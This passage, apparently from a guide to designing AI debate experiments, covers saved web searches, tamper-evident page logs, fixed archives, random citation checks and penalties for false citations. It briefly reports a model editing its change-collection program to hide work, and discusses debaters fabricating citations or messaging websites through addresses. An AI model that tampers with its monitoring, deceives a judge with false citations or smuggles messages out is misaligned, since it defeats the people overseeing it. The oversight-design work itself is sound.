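**Search access for the judge.** A judge who can search doesn't have to rely on what the debaters chose to cite, and people can learn a lot by searching. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to study political topics with a chatbot or with their own internet searches, and both groups gained about the same amount of knowledge. But no one was trying to steer those people towards a false answer. In a debate, a judge might simply search for the claim the more persuasive debater had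 just made.

Search also takes the judge's time, can lead the judge to planted pages, and reduces the inequality that many experiments are designed to study. To find out whether the debate helped, the designer should have some judges search for the same length of time without seeing the debate, then compare how often the two groups are right.

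## Allowing web search while keeping a record the judge can check

Debaters can search the web before the debate and then argue over a closed set of documents. A program saves every page they open, and the debate uses only the saved copies. This lets debaters choose their own evidence, and anyone checking a citation later can read the same text they did.

### Search first, then debate

A *saved-search debate* has four steps:

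1. Each debater learns which answer it must defend and searches the live web, with a fixed number of queries and page views.
2. A program saves each page at the moment a debater opens it.
3. Each debater receives everything the other one opened, and has time to read it.
4. The experimenter turns off the search tool, and the debaters may cite only the saved pages.

After the debaters exchange pages, one of them may find a study it can't answer. The designer can then allow a few more queries, as long as the debaters exchange the new pages too. Someone always searches last, so the designer should announce the number of search rounds in advance.

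The main drawback of this procedure is that a debater can't look up a point that first comes up in the second speech. In return, nobody has to trust that a page hasn't changed. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use live online services, reports that when researchers repeated 938 recorded calls to these services, only 33% gave identical results. Almost all of the others still worked but returned something different. For scholarly and government sources ranked by search, 19–25% of results were the same.

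Search rankings change quickly too. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), researchers ran the same searches twice, about three months apart, using 2,000 questions from each of two datasets. They measured how much the top three pages overlapped, ignoring order, on a scale where two lists that share two of their three pages score 0.5. The average was 0.47 on one dataset and 0.40 on the other. The researchers think the quality of the evidence changed less than the pages did, which is reassuring for average accuracy but doesn't help a judge who needs one particular page.

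### What to save

| What the program records | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Search provider, query and time | Lets the opponent see whether the wording favoured one answer |
| The ranked results, including those the debater ignored | Shows what the debater passed over |
| Address, title and time of each page opened | Identifies the source |
| The whole page, and the part the debater received | Lets a checker read a quotation in context |
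| A fingerprint (hash) of each saved file | Reveals later changes to the copy |

*VistaHop* (2026), which describes a test of search agents, recommends recording most of the search details because the provider doesn't disclose which version of its ranking software it is running. *SciHazard* (2026) describes software that makes searches repeatable by storing each response under a hash of the query, the search settings and the date limit. If someone runs the same search again, the software returns the stored response. That hash identifies the request, so the designer needs a second hash of the page's text to detect changes to the page.

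A fingerprint is useful only if nobody can secretly replace both it and the file. To prevent this, the experimenter can publish the list of fingerprints before the debate starts, or give it to someone outside the project. If publishing the pages themselves might infringe copyright, the experimenter can publish their addresses and fingerprints and let reviewers see the copies on request.

The search tool should be read-only. A debater that can post to the web could write a page and then cite it, or ask someone else for the answer. The tool should also open only addresses that appear in search results or on pages already opened, because a debater that can type any address could send a website a message by writing it into the address.

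The log has to be stored where the debater can't edit it, or the judge can't rely on it as evidence. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long engineering tasks and kept the web tools outside the agents' workspace, which had no internet connection. The tools supplied pages only from a saved snapshot. The researchers found attempts to cheat in only 38 of 2,912 runs, but in one of them a model called Inkling tried to hide work outside the permitted files by editing the program that collected its changes, and later undid the edit.

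A filter, either a person or a program, may also be needed to remove pages that give away the answer. It shouldn't have access to the correct answer, because that could influence which evidence gets through. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABENCH, a system in which AI agents forecast events whose outcomes are already known. A language model checks whether each web page was public before the forecast date, without seeing the question or the outcome. It withheld 16.0% of about 300,000 pages, including any whose timing was unclear. The paper contrasts this with an earlier system whose filter had access to the answers and withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast turned out to be right.

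### A search engine over a fixed archive

Debaters can instead search a large archive collected in advance. They still have to write queries and choose what to read, but the same query can return the same results every time. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) provides the best-known archive of this kind. It is based on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find online.

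To build the archive, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every part of the question. Fourteen students then checked the pages and marked the passages that provided the evidence, which took more than 400 hours. The researchers added misleading pages by breaking each question into about seven simpler ones and saving the Google results for those. The final archive has 100,195 documents for 830 questions. On average, each question has 6.1 documents with evidence and about 76 that don't help.

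Because the documents stay the same, an experimenter can change the search software and measure the effect. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions without searching. It answered 55.9% when it searched the archive with BM25, which matches words, and 70.1% with newer software that compares meanings. A debater that loses with BM25 might therefore have won with a better search engine.

GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, which is lower than its best score on the archive. The archive may be easier than the web because its builders made sure it contained the evidence and included relatively few distracting pages. GPT-5 scored 26.2% without searching, which is high for questions this hard, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been in its training data.

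The marked documents also let researchers find out why an agent failed. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it was given all the evidence and 14.6% when it had to search with BM25, so its main problem was finding the documents. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses the same labels to separate agents that never found enough evidence from those that found it and still answered wrongly. In a debate, these labels would show whether a debater that failed to quote the decisive passage had ever seen it.

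Agents often don't cite evidence they have found. Claude Opus 4 retrieved 50.8% of the evidence documents and cited 36.7%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B retrieved 52.6% and cited 29.3%. Yet gpt-oss-120B answered 42.9% of questions correctly, compared with 36.1% for Opus 4. A judge who sees only the citations could easily prefer the weaker answer.

To build a fixed archive, the researchers had to drop 436 questions, about a third of the original set, often because o3 or the students could not find enough evidence or because a page was no longer available. The archive contains only text, so it leaves out interactive pages and video. It may also over-represent pages that o3 finds easily, and some documents probably contain evidence that nobody marked.

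*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss more directly by running the same agents on the live web and on saved pages. The average score fell from 0.51 live to 0.46 on saved pages for agents using o3, and from 0.48 to 0.39 for those using Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on both (0.45 live and 0.46 saved). The models' ranking stayed broadly similar, but with 89 tasks and two runs of each, small differences are weak evidence.

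A frozen collection can make a task harder by missing an important page, or easier by missing misleading ones. Bosse and colleagues think the misleading pages are harder to collect, because a researcher can predict how to reach the right answer but not all the ways to go wrong. So in a debate, an archive may give the dishonest side less to cite than the web would. News is often missing as well, because many news sites block Common Crawl, a public web archive that the researchers used to fill gaps.

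Saving pages doesn't guarantee repeatable search results either. Bosse and colleagues sent each query to Google and removed any page they had no copy of, so the order of the results could still change. FABENCH avoids this by ranking pages using only its own archive of about 20 million news captures and several hundred Wikipedia articles.

Later archives are larger or less tailored to their questions. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) calls the BrowseComp-Plus archive "relatively small" and introduces a version based on Wikipedia. *CORE* (2026) uses this version with 232 questions and about 6.1 million articles. *CORE* also pairs BrowseComp-Plus questions with ClimbMix, a web collection that other researchers built for a different purpose. Collections like this are a better model for debate on open questions because nobody picked the documents with an answer in mind.

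Training debaters may still require live search. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compares small research agents and finds that those trained on static or simulated web pages did worse than those trained on the live web. The agents also differed in other ways, so the type of web access may explain only part of the difference in performance.

### How many citations to check

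If nobody has time to read every cited page and see whether it supports the debater's sentence, the judge or an assistant can check a random sample. Suppose a debater makes *n* citations, *f* of them are false, and the checker reads *k*. The chance of finding at least one false citation is

1 − C(*n* − *f*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If two of 12 citations are false, there are C(12, 3) = 220 ways to choose three to check, and 120 of those include no false citation. The checker therefore has a 100 in 220 chance, or about 45%, of finding at least one.

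| False citations among 12 | Three checks | Six checks | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| Two | 45% | 77% | 91% |
| Four | 75% | 97% | 99.8% |

Spot checks are good at catching a debater that regularly misuses sources, but they often miss a single lie, which may decide the debate. The table's figures also hold only if the checker recognises every false citation it reads. If it recognises only 80% of them, the chance that three checks find at least one of two false citations falls from 45% to 37%.

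The opponent can often choose better than chance, since it can read all the saved pages before deciding which citations to challenge. If it recognises either of the two false citations, a single check is enough. But an opponent that is a copy of the same model may overlook the same mistakes, and an opponent may also challenge a correct but complicated citation to waste the judge's time.

A safer method is for the opponent to choose two citations and a program to draw a third at random after the speech ends. If the opponent chooses no better than at random, the checks have the same 45% chance of catching a false citation. If it avoids both false citations, the random check still has a 20% chance of finding one, because two of the remaining ten are false.

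*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a person interprets it. The checker should therefore also be able to mark a citation as accurate but missing important context, and show the judge the missing passage.

### Making false citations unprofitable

If the judge simply ignores a false citation that a checker finds, the debater has little reason not to try. It loses some of its word limit when caught and gains when it isn't. Suppose an undetected false citation is worth *g* to the debater, the chance of detection is *c*, and the debater pays a penalty *p* when caught. Adding the citation is unprofitable on average if

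*p* > *g* × (1 − *c*) ÷ *c*

If a checker picks three of 12 citations at random, each has a one in four chance of being checked, so the penalty for a false citation has to be more than three times the gain from it. If a false citation raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points and a win is worth 1 point, the penalty must be above 0.3. If the checker recognises only 80% of false citations, the chance of catching one, *c*, falls to 0.2 and the penalty must be above 0.4. With six checks by a perfect checker, a penalty above 0.1 is enough.

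The penalty should apply to each false citation found. If the penalty is instead a single fixed amount, each further false citation adds less to the expected penalty. With three checks, the first raises the chance of being caught by 25 percentage points, the second by 20 and the third by 16.

The penalty should reduce the debater's training reward without affecting the verdict. A model that isn't in training receives no reward, so the designer would have to test whether telling it about a penalty changes its behavior. Honest debaters will sometimes be penalized too. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of good citations, an honest debater has a 14% chance of at least one penalty in three checks. The designer can limit the harm to honest debaters by having a second person confirm each rejection, and by making the penalty smaller for a copying error than for a source that contradicts the claim.

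### Measuring what search adds

To find out how search affects a debate, the experimenter can run the same questions in four ways, or *arms*, with the same models, word limits and kind of judge.

| Arm | Where the evidence comes from | What the change from the row above shows |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The debaters' training | |
| Closed set | Documents the experimenter chose | The value of having documents |
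| Saved search | Pages the debaters found before the debate | The effect of letting debaters choose |
| Live search | Pages the debaters find during the debate | The effect of searching for replies, along with any added noise |

The experimenter should assign judges to arms at random, never show a judge the same question twice, and, as far as possible, run the arms in the same period. The comparison also depends on the quality of the closed set, because a badly chosen one will make search look better than it is.

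FABENCH comes close to this comparison, but it tests single agents without a debate or judge. Eight models forecast the same 287 events without tools, with a saved archive, with screened web search, and with both. Wang and colleagues scored the forecasts so that always answering "50%" earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.3 without tools, 57.6 with the archive, 58.3 with web search, and 58.4 with both.

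All eight models did better with documents. On average, the archive alone provided about four fifths of the gain from using both sources, and the advantage of using both over just one was not statistically significant for any model. Web search mattered more for technology, health and culture, where the deciding facts were often on company or regulators' websites that the news archive didn't cover. If debate is similar, most of the benefit will come from having relevant documents at all, and it will be hard to detect a difference between the saved and live arms.

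Debaters who are offered web search may not use it. Cole and colleagues ran 26 engineering tasks with and without web search and found no measurable average effect, but few agents searched unless the researchers told them to. Of the 180 ideas from the web that reached an agent's final work, the same model had also come up with 132 in runs without search. Experimenters should therefore count how many debaters searched and how many cited what they found.

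The number of judgements needed depends on the size of the difference. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time in one arm and 60% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual two-sided 5% test, each arm needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

independent judgements, or 1,412 for all four arms. Telling 70% from 65% takes nearly 1,400 per arm. An experiment designed to detect ten points therefore can't show that saved search is as good as live search, only that any difference is probably not very large.

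Seven judgements on each of 50 questions make 350, but they aren't independent, because some questions are easier than others. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation that comes from differences between questions. If this is 0.3, the 350 judgements are worth about 350 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.3), or 125 independent ones. Adding questions helps more than adding judges to each question.

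Using the same questions in every arm reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose two arms give different verdicts on 20% of the questions, with the first arm alone right on 15% of all questions and the second alone right on 5%. About 155 questions, each judged once in each arm, are then enough to detect the ten-point difference in accuracy.

The experimenter should repeat the live arm on several days to estimate the noise. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), scores from three repeats of a test on live websites had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points. Debates can vary much more, as PROClaim's runs did even with a fixed collection.

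To separate the noise due to search from the noise due to the models, the experimenter can also repeat the debates with the saved pages. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points across repeats with new searches and 3 points across repeats with the saved pages, searching contributes about √(4² − 3²), or 2.6 points. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, so ten would be better if the budget allows.

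### The deer debate, from search to verdict

Suppose the question is whether lower night-time speed limits reduced deer collisions in fourteen counties. The experimenter has an unpublished state review, which found that the limits made no difference. Debater B is therefore right, but neither debater can find the review by searching the web.

Each debater gets ten queries. Debater A searches for "lower night speed limit fewer deer collisions" and opens 14 pages, including the 2021 study that reports a 31% fall. Debater B opens 11 pages, mostly crash statistics. The program saves all 25 pages, and the experimenter sends the list of their fingerprints to a colleague.

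In the original debate, B said the study didn't exist, but now B has a copy. Near the end, B finds a table that A didn't mention, showing that collisions fell by 29% in neighbouring counties that kept the old limit. B uses two extra queries to look for an explanation and finds a weather report describing an unusually mild winter. A receives that page before the debate starts.

A's speeches contain 12 citations, and the program finds all the quoted passages in the saved pages. Two of the passages don't support the sentences that cite them. One is about insurance claims, which A presents as collisions, and the other is about moose. B challenges the insurance citation and the 31% figure, and the program picks a page at random, which is about braking distances.

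The checker rejects the insurance citation and accepts the other two. The judge ignores A's sentence about insurance, and A loses 0.4 points in training. B quotes the 29% figure and argues that the weather probably explains most of the fall in both groups of counties. A replies that 31% is still more than 29%, but the judge doesn't think such a small difference shows much and gives B's answer a probability of 80%.

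Nobody notices the moose citation until the experimenter later reads all of A's sources and counts it among the errors the checks missed. A second team can give the same saved pages to new debaters and judges, but it would have to search again to find out whether the original debaters were lucky to find that study.

### What to report

*LongSearchEval* (2026) separates recalculating scores from saved records, running the evaluating models again, and revisiting the live web. Only the first should give exactly the same result. Readers need to know which of these they can do, along with the following:

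- the models, instructions, word limits and judges, and what each judge could see
- who could search and when, the search provider, the dates, the limits on queries and pages, and how often debaters used them
- which pages the experimenter blocked or removed, and whether whoever did so knew the correct answer
- where to find the saved pages, or their addresses and fingerprints
- where the correct answers came from, and how often judges were right without a debate
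- how many citations someone checked, who chose them, how many failed on each side, and what the penalty was
- the number of questions, judgements and repeated runs, the variation between runs, and any debates the experimenter left out
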